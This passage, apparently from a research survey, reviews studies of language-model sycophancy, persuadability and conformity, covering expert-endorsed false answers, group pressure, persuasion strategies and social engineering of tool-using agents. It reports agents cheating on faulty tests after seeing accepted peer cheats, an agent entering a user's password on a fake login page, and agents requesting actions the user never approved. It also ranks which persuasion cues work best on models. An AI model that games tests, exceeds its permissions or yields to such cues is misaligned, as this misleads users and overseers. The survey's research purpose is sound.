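Later work focuses less on simulating people and more on whether a model keeps a correct answer. *PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) tested 22 models on 1,302 multiple-choice questions in 13 subjects. It gave each model every question twice, once plain and once with a sentence in which an experienced professional confidently endorsed a wrong option. The follow rate is the share of questions on which the model then gave the professional's wrong answer. It ranged from 4% for GPT-5 to 94% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small open model from Alibaba. GPT-4 had a follow rate of 80% and its accuracy fell from 72% to 18%, whereas its successor, GPT-4.1, had a follow rate of 10% and lost only two percentage points of accuracy.

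The follow rate can overstate the expert's influence, because a model may have chosen the same wrong option anyway. GPT-5 gave the expert's wrong answer on 47 questions, but on 35 of them it had given the same answer without any expert. It switched to the expert's answer on 12 questions, or 0.9%, while GPT-4 switched on 920, or 71%. GPT-4's follow rate was about 22 times GPT-5's, but it switched about 77 times as often.

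However, this comparison does not isolate the effect of authority. The plain version contains no suggestion at all, so GPT-4's collapse could come from the speaker's credentials, the confident suggestion itself, or both. A matched control would keep the claim that a particular option is correct but remove the speaker's profession.

Models seem more likely to follow false claims on subjects they know less well. GPT-5 followed 9% of the false claims about global facts and none of those about elementary mathematics. University of Arizona researchers repeated false statements to seven older models over long conversations. The university's own account, University of Arizona News' *Study* (2026), reports that all seven were more susceptible on obscure topics. GPT-3.5 reaffirmed misinformation most readily and Claude 3.5 Sonnet least.

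The Arizona team also ranked the models by how they responded to increasingly argumentative prompts. DeepSeek-R1 ranked as the most persuadable, but mostly because it tended to answer sarcastically and the researchers could not reliably interpret the sarcasm. Some models also alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement, so their results depend on the turn at which the researcher stops scoring.

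### Eleven ways to argue for a false fact

PARROT used one kind of cue, while Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared eleven in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*. They had a model write messages arguing for false alternatives to 1,919 facts, such as the city where a certain writer worked. The instructions either named a strategy or let the model choose. The same model then read each message and answered a question about the fact. An attempt succeeded if the model gave the false answer.

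The table gives the success rate with no assigned strategy, then the change in percentage points for six of the eleven strategies. The GPT-4o figures are approximate because they are averages of its results in four subject areas, weighted by the size of each area.

| Strategy | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Falcon 3 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None assigned (%) | 29.0 | 44.4 | 68.1 | 19 |
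| Fluency | +11.8 | +8.9 | +8.0 | +11 |
| Scarcity | +12.7 | +1.8 | +1.2 | +4 |
| Repetition | −3.0 | +10.9 | +5.0 | +4 |
| Authority | +4.0 | −2.3 | −6.6 | +2 |
| Conformity | −8.2 | −1.3 | +3.0 | −8 |
| Flattery | −8.1 | −10.2 | −2.6 | −11 |

Fluency, or making a claim easy to take in, isn't one of Cialdini's principles, but it raised success by at least eight points on every model. Scarcity raised success on every model, but by a large amount only on LLaMA. Flattery lowered success on all four models, though only slightly on Falcon. Authority and conformity did not consistently raise or lower it.

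These figures are hard to interpret as measures of susceptibility because each model was responding to messages it had written itself. LLaMA's 12.7 points for scarcity could mean that it yields to scarcity appeals or that it writes unusually good ones. Ju and colleagues also tested every pairing of writer and reader models, and GPT-4o resisted persuasion best, but they did not assign strategies in that experiment.

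The baseline also contains cues. GPT-4o labelled as flattery 26% of the messages that Qwen had written without instructions and 29% of Falcon's, so the table partly measures the effect of replacing one tactic with another. Many of the authority messages also did more than invoke a title. They cited invented studies and institutes, which a reader who couldn't check them could reasonably take for evidence.

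### When changing an answer is correct

A model should change its answer when the user is right, so *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes pressure messages from evidence messages. A pressure message disagrees without adding information, for instance by asking whether the model is sure. An evidence message supplies something relevant to the question, such as a reference note. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin (2026) uses "pressure capitulation" for abandoning a correct answer because someone objects, and "evidence blindness" for ignoring the information provided. Training a model to stand firm can easily reduce pressure capitulation but cause evidence blindness.

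The flip rate, the share of answers a model changes after the user pushes back, cannot tell these failures apart. Suppose two imaginary models each give 100 wrong answers. The user replies to 50 of them with good evidence and to the other 50 with nothing but insistence:

| Model | Flips after evidence (of 50) | Flips after pressure (of 50) | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 2 | 20% |
| B | 2 | 18 | 20% |

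Model A changes 36% of its answers when there is a reason to and 4% when there isn't. These rates are reversed for Model B, but both models have an overall flip rate of 20%.

Checking the flips against an answer key only partly shows whether a model had good reasons to change its answer. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that SycEval, a 2025 benchmark, sorts changes into false reversals and helpful corrections. SycEval's headline rate of sycophancy was about 58%, which looks much less alarming given that most of those changes were from wrong to right, according to Celebi and colleagues. But a model that gives way to everybody will also correct its mistakes whenever the user happens to be right. Both models in the example above could therefore make the same number of corrections, even though only model A would have good reasons for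 them.

Some answers also change without any pressure. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) put a verdict in the conversation, then added a neutral remark from the user, who mentioned only having looked at the question again that evening. An early version of the open model OLMo-3 7B, from the first stage of training, abandoned the verdict with a mean probability of 0.46. A researcher who counted only changes after an objection would have attributed nearly all of that instability to the objection. Finished models are steadier. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of answers, compared with 15–34% for an explicit false claim.

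*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) tests the same model with both misleading and corrective persuasion. The corrective test is needed because a model that never changed its answers would score well for resisting persuasion on the misleading test alone. Under sustained misleading persuasion, GPT-4o's accuracy on a difficult multiple-choice test was 27.32%.

### Separating evidence from pressure

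*BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) varies evidence and pressure independently around one proposition, for example that a patient should receive antibiotics. Each scenario has four versions, with and without a relevant new fact, and with and without a request from someone who wants a particular conclusion. The fact and the request favour the same conclusion. As controls, the versions without the fact include a remark that favours that conclusion but gives no evidence for it, and the versions without the request describe the same person expressing no preference.

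The evidence effect, E, is the average change from adding the fact, measured once without pressure and once with it. The pressure effect, P, is the average change from adding pressure, measured once without the fact and once with it. When the model chooses between oppose, uncertain and support, the change is the probability that an answer given with the addition is closer to the favoured conclusion than an answer given without it, minus the probability that it is further away. The change ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative P means that the model moved away from what the person wanted.

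Guo and Cui ran 36 scenarios on two small open models. They asked for a judgement on the proposition and, separately, for a recommended action:

| Model | Response | Evidence effect | Pressure effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Judgement | 0.352 | 0.116 |
| Qwen3-8B | Action | −0.042 | 0.182 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Judgement | 0.201 | 0.015 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Action | 0.066 | −0.022 |

Qwen looks sensible when it gives a judgement, because the new fact shifts its judgement about three times as much as the pressure does. When it recommends an action in the same scenarios, the pressure has a clear effect but the fact does not. Testing only one response format would have given an incomplete description of the model.

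The choice of control matters as much. In a further analysis of Qwen, Guo and Cui replaced the control, a person with no preference, with a person who encouraged the model to weigh the evidence. The estimated effect of pressure on judgements changed from 0.082 to −0.130, and both estimates were statistically distinguishable from zero. The sign changed because of the new control, not because Qwen began to resist the pressure. The encouragement itself shifted the answers, and the effect is calculated by subtracting the control.

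A model's answers can also move a lot even when the average shift is near zero. When Guo and Cui told Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, to disregard pressure, its probability estimates moved about 9 points less in the requested direction, but total movement, ignoring direction, rose by almost 7 points. Some of the apparent resistance was therefore movement in the opposite direction, which is still an effect of the pressure.

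BeliefScope separates evidence from pressure more cleanly than any other design here, but its numbers are fragile. The models are small, and each gave only three responses per condition. The finding about actions also reverses between runs. Qwen's evidence effect was 0.22 below its pressure effect in the main analysis but 0.30 above it in the further analysis, which used the same neutral control. Different generation settings probably explain the reversal, since Guo and Cui found that matching the settings shrank or reversed several differences between Qwen and Llama.

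### Arguments before a legal decision-maker

A judge has a duty to be persuadable, and a hard case may have no agreed right answer. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented. Four models wrote 1,200 arguments as advocates. Twenty model set-ups, some of which were the same model with different amounts of reasoning, acted as judges and read one argument from each side before deciding.

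Because the experiment assigned advocates to sides at random, each advocate would win half the time if the judge ignored the arguments. Suttle and Lillis define persuadability as the distance from that 50%, so a judge that favours one advocate in 75% of trials scores 0.25. Every set-up was persuadable to some degree, with scores from 0.08 to 0.20 when averaged over all pairs of advocates. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in between 63% and just over 90% of trials, depending on the judge.

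A model with a low score can still be easy to persuade. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning had one of the lowest scores, but reversing the order of the two sides changed its verdict in 58% of trials, compared with 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When GPT-5 nano read only an argument for the side it had originally decided against, it switched in 82% of cases. It was also bad at telling which of two arguments was better, so the effects of competing advocates roughly cancelled out.

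The one-sided trials also tested social pressure. Suttle and Lillis presented the opposing argument either in a fresh prompt or as a user's reply to the judge's earlier verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the larger reasoning allowance, changed its verdict in 11% of cases in the first format and 55% in the second. The legal content was the same, so evidence cannot explain the extra 44 points. The commitment principle predicts the opposite, because a judge that has already announced a verdict should be more reluctant to abandon it. GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning fit that prediction, falling from 17% to 11%, but all four Claude set-ups changed their verdicts more often in the second format.

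It is less clear how much the models respond to legal merit. Advocates that had seen a summary of the arguments from the real case beat otherwise identical advocates in all eight comparisons, but with win rates of only 51–68%. Two law graduates who compared pairs of arguments agreed on just 100 of 180, so human judgement is a weak standard. Both graduates preferred GPT-5.1's arguments, as the models did, but neither ranked GPT-4o last, whereas the models consistently did.

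### Which of two instructions to follow

Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*, studied choices with no correct answer. They gave five open models pairs of harmless but incompatible instructions, such as to argue that remote work helps productivity and to argue that it harms it. With no added phrase, the models usually tried to do both. The researchers then put a short phrase before the second instruction and counted how often the model followed only the second instruction. They wrote 400 phrases, about 30 for each of 13 strategies, and tested them on 50 pairs of instructions.

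The control was nonsense text of similar length in the same position. With no phrase at all, the models followed only the second instruction 3.8% of the time. Nonsense text raised that to 26.3%, and a meaningful phrase raised it to 46.9%. So slightly more than half of the phrase's apparent effect came from adding any text there.

The control also changes which model looks most susceptible:

| Model | Nonsense (%) | Cue (%) | Lift (points) |
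|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 42.1 | 63.7 | 21.6 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 42.1 | 60.1 | 18.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 21.3 | 44.3 | 23.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 12.0 | 40.0 | 28.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 14.2 | 26.6 | 12.4 |

Kimi K2 is the most susceptible of the five models by lift. Geng and colleagues describe it as less susceptible than the Qwen models and suggest that its training for agentic work may explain this, but the difference they describe reflects its lower starting rate.

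The strategies ranked in a very similar order of effectiveness across models (Kendall's W was 0.84, on a scale from 0 for no agreement between rankings to 1 for identical rankings). Reciprocity, claims of official status and direct commands to override worked best. Social proof and hypothetical framing worked worst and, averaged over the five models, did no better than nonsense.

This is good evidence that the same phrases affect different models in similar ways, although W, like the Wharton rank correlations, compares strategies, not models. The models also may not have done anything wrong. If a user marks one of two conflicting instructions as urgent, it is reasonable to guess that the user wants that one followed.

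### Which principles recur

The agreement largely disappears when studies use different designs. The next table compares the average lifts in the Wharton group's 2026 refusal study, the range across models in Ju and colleagues' experiment, and the average lift over nonsense text in Geng and colleagues' experiment. All figures are in percentage points.

| Principle | Refusals (Wharton, 2026) | False facts | Competing instructions |
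|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 10 | −7 to +4 | 19 |
| Liking or flattery | 7 | −11 to −3 | 25 |
| Scarcity or urgency | 9 | +1 to +13 | 26 |
| Social proof | 19 | −8 to +3 | 0 |
| Reciprocity | 7 | not tested | 37 |
| Commitment | 36 | not tested | 12 |

Scarcity or urgency is the only principle with a positive effect throughout, though the effect was very small for two of the four models in the middle column. Authority usually works, but it fails on some models when the aim is to plant a false fact. In the instruction experiment, claims of official status produced a larger lift than endorsements (36 points against 19). Liking makes models easier to persuade with requests but harder to persuade of facts, perhaps because compliments don't make a claim more believable.

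The six principles rank in nearly opposite orders in the refusal and instruction columns, with a rank correlation of about −.84 (approximate 95% interval from −.98 to just below zero). With only six points the estimate is imprecise, but strong agreement between the two orders is very unlikely.

Differences in how the experiments implemented each principle probably explain much of the reversal. The Wharton commitment cue was a real earlier exchange in which the model had done something similar, while Geng and colleagues used a single sentence appealing to consistency. The Wharton reciprocity control already included a gift, so the cue had less to add. In the instruction experiment, an example of reciprocity reminds the model of the user's patience and then asks for help "now", which also hints at urgency. Social proof was only a sentence about what others do, and showing a model the answers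 of an actual group may have a different effect.

Different wordings of the same principle also vary widely in effect. Geng and colleagues' ten best phrases won 74–85% of the time, while their ten worst won less than 11% of the time. Geng and colleagues averaged over about 30 phrases per strategy, whereas the Wharton studies used one pair of messages per principle. Where their results differ on a principle's strength, the average over many phrases is more trustworthy, at least for short cues.

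### Whether larger and reasoning models resist more

Larger models usually follow a flatly asserted false claim less often. In PARROT, the follow rate fell from 94% to 69% to 36% as size increased across three Qwen2.5 models, and from 79% to 52% to 40% across three Gemma 3 models. Training matters at least as much as size, since the small GPT-4o mini followed the claim 18% of the time and the older GPT-4 followed it 80% of the time.

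In the clearest comparison, reasoning lowered Grok 4 Fast's follow rate from 33% to 8%. More accurate first answers don't fully explain the drop, because among questions Grok first got right, it switched to the expert's wrong option on 23% without reasoning and 4% with it. But reasoning models still sometimes abandon correct answers. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reversed correct judgements in 18% of trials.

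The legal trials gave less consistent results. The large closed models changed their verdicts in 7–19% of cases when given a one-sided argument in a fresh prompt. But DeepSeek's models, which Suttle and Lillis also class as large, changed theirs in about 75%, much like Qwen3-8B. Set-ups with more reasoning were less persuadable in 19 of 30 comparisons, when chance alone would give about 15. Several small models looked more resistant than large ones when advocates argued both sides, because the small models could not distinguish a strong argument from a weak one.

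With competing instructions, size had the opposite effect. The larger model in each family had the larger lift, 23 points against 12 for Mistral and 22 against 18 for Qwen. Geng and colleagues suspect that Mistral 7B is too weak to pick up on social cues. A more capable model is likely to know more facts, which helps it resist false ones, and to better understand claims of rank or urgency, which helps it respond to them.

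## Experiments on group pressure

Psychologists usually study social proof by having a participant hear each member of a group give the same wrong answer, which is a stronger cue than a sentence about what other people do. Participants conform if they switch to the group's answer. Researchers have adapted this set-up for language models, first with stated answers and more recently with agents, which are models that can take actions with tools.

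### Asch's lines and two reasons to conform

These studies are modeled on an experiment that Solomon Asch described in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955). He seated one college student among six to eight others and asked each to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. The others were secretly working for him, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all chose the same wrong line. The 123 real participants gave the wrong answer on 36.8% of those 12 trials, whereas people who judge such lines alone make mistakes less than 1% of the time. About a quarter of the participants never went along with the group, while a few nearly always did.

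A single opponent had almost no effect, with an error rate of 3.6%. The rate rose to 13.6% with two opponents and 31.8% with three, and larger groups added little. One partner who answered correctly cut errors to about a quarter of their usual rate. A dissenter whose answer was even worse than the majority's also reduced errors, to 9%, so breaking the unanimity helped even when nobody else gave the right answer.

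Recent studies still find the effect. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports an error rate of 33% in Switzerland, or 25% when correct answers earned money. It also cites a meta-analysis of 44 close replications with an average error rate of 25%. It is less clear that conformity is a trait. Asch's participants behaved consistently from trial to trial, but he left open whether the same people would conform in other situations. Franzen and Mader measured intelligence, self-esteem, need for approval and five broad personality traits, and found a convincing link with conformity only for openness.

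*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) separated two reasons people may follow a group. Informational influence means accepting what others say as evidence about reality. Normative influence means conforming to what others expect, for example to avoid ridicule. The experimenters varied Asch's procedure, with 24 trials on which the group was wrong. Participants made 7.08 errors on average when face to face with the group, and 5.92 when they sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button. Most of the effect remained when answers were anonymous, although some participants hadn't realised that they were. When the experimenters offered theatre tickets to the most accurate groups, errors in the anonymous version more than doubled to 12.47, and seven of the 15 participants mentioned feeling an obligation to the others.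 When participants wrote down an answer before hearing the group, face-to-face errors fell to 1.67.

### A vote with no right answer

Factual questions can't separate the two influences, because the group might know the answer. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto et al. (2026) had six models vote on whether a meeting of 20 people should display a banana or an apple. The prompt assigned the model a private preference and reported that several colleagues preferred the other fruit. One sentence then described the ballot as either secret or visible to everyone under the voter's name. The colleagues' opinions were the same in both versions, so any difference in votes can't come from what the colleagues know.

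Four of the six models voted with their colleagues more often when the ballot was named. Five did so more often when the vote would count in a performance review. Naming the ballot had no effect on GPT-5.1, but the review had a strong one. Four models conformed more to permanent teammates than to strangers they would never work with again. Llama 3.1 70B could not show this effect because it already conformed every time on a named ballot. Nothing changed how Llama 3.1 8B voted, including a statement that the colleagues had seen the room and knew its colours.

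Some of the cues that influenced the models had little to do with the decision. When a record of past meetings showed colleagues backing one speaker, four models became more likely to follow that speaker. Three were also more likely to follow a different person in the same colour shirt, though one model became less likely to.

These results are suggestive, but they come from a single trivial choice. Bito and colleagues collected 120 votes per condition, but they ran five of the six models at or near temperature zero, so the repeated votes add little information. As with the Wharton group's short scenes, a model could also be predicting what the character in the prompt would do, and employees tend to be more careful when their names are visible. The outward behaviour matches normative influence in people, but the experiment can't show that the model has anything like a wish to fit in.

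### Wrong answers from insiders and outsiders

In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested 12 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on nine tasks with correct answers, including a version of Asch's lines drawn with text characters. Each model first answered the questions alone. It then saw each question it had got right again in a new conversation, after seven participants had all given the same wrong letter.

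The models adopted the group's answer 13.3% of the time, about half the average in the human replications. Llama 3.2 3B was an outlier, conforming in 40.8% of trials, while no other model exceeded 16.9%. Models also conformed more on tasks that were hard for other models. On the line task, which small models have trouble reading, five of the 12 models exceeded the 32% conformity rate that Soffer and colleagues take from Asch's earlier work. Asking the models to reason before answering halved the overall rate to 6.7%.

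The next experiment changed only who the seven participants were. In one version, a sentence assigned the model to Group Blue, and the participants belonged to either Group Blue or Group Green. Other versions divided the participants into AI systems and humans, or into the model's own family and GPT models. On average across the three versions, the model agreed with a wrong majority in 16.7% of trials when the majority came from its own group and in 7.6% when it came from the other group. People showed the same pattern much more strongly in a 1990 experiment by Abrams and colleagues, where the rates were 58% and 8%.

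The meaningless colours had the largest effect. Models followed a wrong majority in 16.4% of trials when it shared their colour and in 4.2% when it had the other colour. Unlike other outsiders, humans were not significantly less influential than participants without labels, and models followed a wrong human majority in 11.8% of trials. Credentials had a larger effect than most group labels. When the prompt described the participants as safety-tested systems, which the models could not check, and gave the model no such status, models followed them in 19.6% of trials, compared with 6.2% for untested systems.

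The clearest difference from people concerned allies. Soffer and colleagues had one of the seven participants give the correct answer, which in Asch's experiment removed most of the pressure. Without group labels, the average conformity rate barely changed (14.1% compared with 13.3%). With labels, it depended on which group the ally came from:

| Wrong majority | No ally (%) | Ally from the model's group (%) | Ally from the other group (%) |
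|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own group | 16.7 | 16.4 | 21.4 |
| Other group | 7.6 | 5.2 | 8.3 |

The models were more likely to follow their own group's mistake when an outsider gave the correct answer. The effect was stronger when credentials set the group apart from the outsider. When the model and the wrong majority were both safety-tested, a correct answer from an untested outsider raised conformity to the majority from 23.5% to 35.8%.

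The effect of an ally depended on model size. The four largest models, with at least 27 billion parameters, conformed slightly less with one ally and even less with each additional ally. In the middle group, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, conformity rose from 10.4% to 13.5% with one ally and fell below its starting rate only when three of the seven participants were correct. People give up the wrong answer once somebody contests it, but smaller models seem to do so when it loses its lead. With reasoning, one ally raised conformity by no more than 1.2 percentage points on any model.

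### From stated answers to actions

In all of these experiments, the model only had to choose an answer. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether peers also change what agents do. The study had 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent was one working session of a model in one round, and more than 16,000 of these sessions used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

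Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to satisfy a particular test and told the agent to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass. Such cheating is a form of reward hacking, earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded.

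Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' earlier submissions. Among agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This gap probably overstates the effect of exposure, because teammates worked on the same problem, and a problem that leads one agent to cheat is likely to lead others to cheat even without seeing an example.

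A further experiment avoided that difficulty by controlling how many accepted cheats the record contained. Adding one accepted cheat to an empty record raised cheating from 44% to 96% on GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9% to 86% on GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% on GPT-5.6 Terra. Luna's 44% is far above the 7% for lone agents because the team instructions said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. With an empty record, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when their instructions included that sentence, while 4 of 68 team agents cheated when theirs did not.

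Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 sessions where it could see an accepted cheat. Other Claude models may behave differently. Vaid cites an experiment by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied reward hacks from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours, with nothing to show that the code had been accepted, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, when honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated reached 30% after three rounds of spreading. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so one visible cheat does not spread on every task.

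These experiments extend the evidence on peers to agents that wrote and submitted code in violation of an explicit rule, which most of them followed when alone. The influence also carried over to new work within a conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had not. The effect largely disappeared (39% against 32%) when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. The cheating therefore depended on what was in the agent's context rather than on any change to the model.

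An accepted cheat shows an agent what others do, shows that the system will pass such work, and supplies code that succeeds where every honest attempt fails. Vaid separated these effects by changing one feature at a time. Cheating fell from 96% to 68% when a line stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so apparent permission matters. It doesn't explain all the cheating, though, because 59 of 172 agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat they saw. Whether the cheat comes from a teammate seems to matter least. Showing lone agents a working cheat with no author raised cheating from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, and attributing it to a teammate whose work had been accepted made no further difference.

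### Social proof, evidence or copied text

If models conform because of the group, removing the group should remove most of the effect. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, tried this with six small open models on seven sets of questions. Each model answered a question, read some inserted text and answered again. The table gives the share of correct answers that the models abandoned:

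| Inserted text | Correct answers abandoned (%) |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3 |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7 |
| An option that does not exist | 15.2 |
| A wrong answer, six times, no speaker | 66.5 |
| The same answer from six numbered people | 57.4 |
| The same answer from six named, chatty peers | 66.8 |
| The same answer from a panel of experts | 79.4 |

The same six lines were more persuasive when unattributed than when attributed to six anonymous people. A study that tested only the attributed version would have reported 57.4% conformity, although none of that figure required a group. The unattributed control removes the majority that social proof depends on, but it doesn't remove every possible source, because readers can still attribute the lines to whoever wrote the prompt.

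The models also do more than repeat the last thing they read. They rarely moved towards an option that didn't exist, and rewording each line made no difference (65.9%). In a separate test on two models, bare assertions overturned 97% of correct answers, but only 52% when the prompt described them as an unrelated random string. The models apparently treat the lines as evidence and discount them when the source looks worthless. But a random string isn't evidence, and assertions described that way still overturned about half of the correct answers, so copying may explain part of the effect.

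Following a group can be reasonable. Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to A and 10% to B, and each of its peers is right 70% of the time. Each independent peer who answers B multiplies the odds of B by 7/3. Three such peers raise the probability of B to about 59%, so the model should switch. If the second and third peers merely copied the first, the probability of B is only about 21%, so the model should keep A. Whether a model should follow its peers therefore depends on how confident it is, how accurate they are and whether they judged independently.

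Small models do badly by this standard. In a test of repetition on two of Hu and Qu's models, one unattributed line overturned 91.6% of correct answers, while six different named speakers overturned 62.7%. Even when a model put more than 99% of its probability on the correct answer, the unattributed lines changed its answer more than half the time.

Newer models seem to discriminate better between plausible and implausible answers under group pressure. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model first filled the gap in a sentence 100 times to establish which words were plausible to it. It then chose between two words, either alone or after up to ten participants had all picked its less preferred word. With ten participants, the share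 choosing that word rose by an average of 49 percentage points if the model had sometimes used it in the first task. The rise was 30 points for unused words close in meaning to the model's preferred word, and zero for unused words far from it in meaning. Asch, however, found that some people accepted a line that was seven inches off. The group seems to influence these models' choice between answers they already find acceptable, which fits informational influence much better than a wish to fit in.

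A model that uses evidence better should also be easier to correct than to mislead, at least where it is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, report the opposite for four small open models. Compared with a split group, unanimous wrong peers made the models abandon 62.9% of their correct answers, up from 15.6%, while unanimous correct peers made them fix 51.5% of their errors, up from 32.7%. But in the split group the correct answer had three votes and each wrong answer had one, so the baseline already favoured the correct answer. The two rates under unanimity are much closer than the two increases. The models also had more to learn on the questions they had got wrong, which were probably harder.

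Some of the effect is still social in a limited sense. The named ballot and the coloured groups changed the models' behaviour even though the peers' answers stayed the same. Neither copying nor a sensible use of evidence would predict this. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, found that a group's expert label mattered more than its size. They interpret deference to experts as a learned habit, since a model in these experiments faces no social consequences for disagreeing. The response to group labels is probably best described as a learned habit too. Human writing often describes people who trust insiders and behave differently when others are watching, and a model can learn those patterns without sharing the motives.

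The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B were both tested by Qu and colleagues and by Soffer and colleagues, whose studies shared several question sets. In Qu and colleagues' study, peers who unanimously gave a wrong answer overturned 95.5% of Qwen's correct answers and 18.4% of Gemma's. In Soffer and colleagues' study, both models were fairly resistant, and neither conformed in more than 16.9% of trials. One difference is that Qu and colleagues left the model's first answer in the conversation and asked it to reconsider, while Soffer and colleagues started a new conversation. Recording an answer first made Deutsch and Gerard's human participants more independent, but it evidently did not protect Qwen.

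## Simulated social engineering of agents that can act

An agent that handles someone's email or money can pay a stranger, publish a draft or disclose a password. Researchers usually score such agents by the actions in a log of tool calls instead of by their words, because a model can recognise a scam and still go along with it. *1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed* (Meller, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 opened a link to an imitation login page, submitted the user's real password, and only then warned the user that the page might be an attempt to steal it.

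A request can come from its stated sender and rest on accurate facts, yet ask for an action the user never allowed. A good test therefore separates who is making the request, what evidence supports its claims, and what the user has permitted.

### One small model, with evidence and permission held fixed

*Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) describes a testbed built around these distinctions. A coordinating agent prepares a short brief about an event or a resource, with help from agents that research, verify and publish. Another agent sends the coordinator misleading messages. Software outside the agents holds the true records and the user's permissions, and the coordinator can see the ones that apply to its task.

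Boots scored two errors separately: marking a claim as verified without support, and requesting an action the user had not approved. A gateway blocked every unapproved action, so the second error measures only attempts. Of the 1,260 episodes, 480 tested authority, 240 commitment, 480 defences and 60 senders that adapt to replies. Every agent was a copy of the small open model Qwen3-4B, running at temperature zero. Because the episodes used only one model, they can't show whether an effect recurs across models.

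Claiming authority had no observed effect. In 60 matched pairs, the sender asked the coordinator to mark a figure as verified although the required record was missing. In one version of each pair, the sender also claimed to be the verification coordinator and certified the figure. The agent never marked the figure as verified in either version. In another 60 pairs, the sender wanted an action that the user had not approved, and the agent requested it every time, with or without the claim of authority.

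The first zero is some evidence that a claimed title doesn't substitute for a missing record on this model, since there was plenty of room for an increase. Even so, 0 out of 60 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, and Boots ran no trials with alternative wordings. The second zero is a ceiling effect, so it isn't evidence about whether the model resists authority.

### Invoking an earlier agreement

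In the commitment comparison, the agent first agreed to prepare a brief with citations and have the evidence reviewed. The sender later proposed an action outside the user's permission, such as releasing the brief externally. In one version, the sender also cited the earlier agreement as a reason to go ahead. This raised unauthorised requests from 43.3% to 96.7%, an increase of 53.3 points (95% interval 41.7 to 65.0). In 32 of the 60 pairs, the agent made an unauthorised request only when the sender cited the agreement, and the reverse never happened. The agent's final briefs were still correct and properly supported in both versions.

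This is a cleaner test than the Wharton group's, in which only the persuasive version included an earlier exchange. Here, both versions contained the same agreement, and only the appeal to it differed. But two further conditions complicate the result:

| What preceded the proposal | Episodes with an unauthorised request (of 60) |
|---|---|
| No earlier exchange | 60 |
| Agent acknowledged a message but agreed to nothing | 4 |
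| Agreement | 26 |
| Agreement, later invoked | 58 |

With no earlier exchange, the agent made an unauthorised request every time. The agreement alone seems to have cut that rate by more than half, and invoking it brought the rate back to almost 100%. The agreement included a promise to verify claims only with supporting records, which may have made the agent more cautious. Boots warns that the condition without a history differs in too many ways to isolate any cause. Still, using that condition as the control, much as the Wharton group did, would have given a commitment lift of −3 points instead of 53.

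The figure of 4 is not evidence of safety either. Those agents never requested the research and verification they needed, and 38 of the 60 agents marked unsupported claims as verified.

The control also has a smaller weakness, because the appeal replaced a sentence prompting the agent to review the proposal on its merits. In Guo and Cui's experiments, encouragement to weigh the evidence shifted answers by itself, so part of the 53 points may come from removing that sentence. Boots acknowledges that the appeal may also have made the request sound more like an instruction.

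Boots then tried two defences on 80 attack episodes each. Without them, 47.5% of episodes contained a violation. Showing the agent where each report had come from raised this to 76.25%, though the experiment can't show why. A second display, which added trusted checks of the evidence and instructions to check permissions, lowered it to 15%. The agent completed all 80 legitimate tasks in every version, so the improvement did not come from refusing everything. All the senders had authenticated identities, which shows that knowing who is asking does little to protect an agent.

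### When the claim passes through other agents

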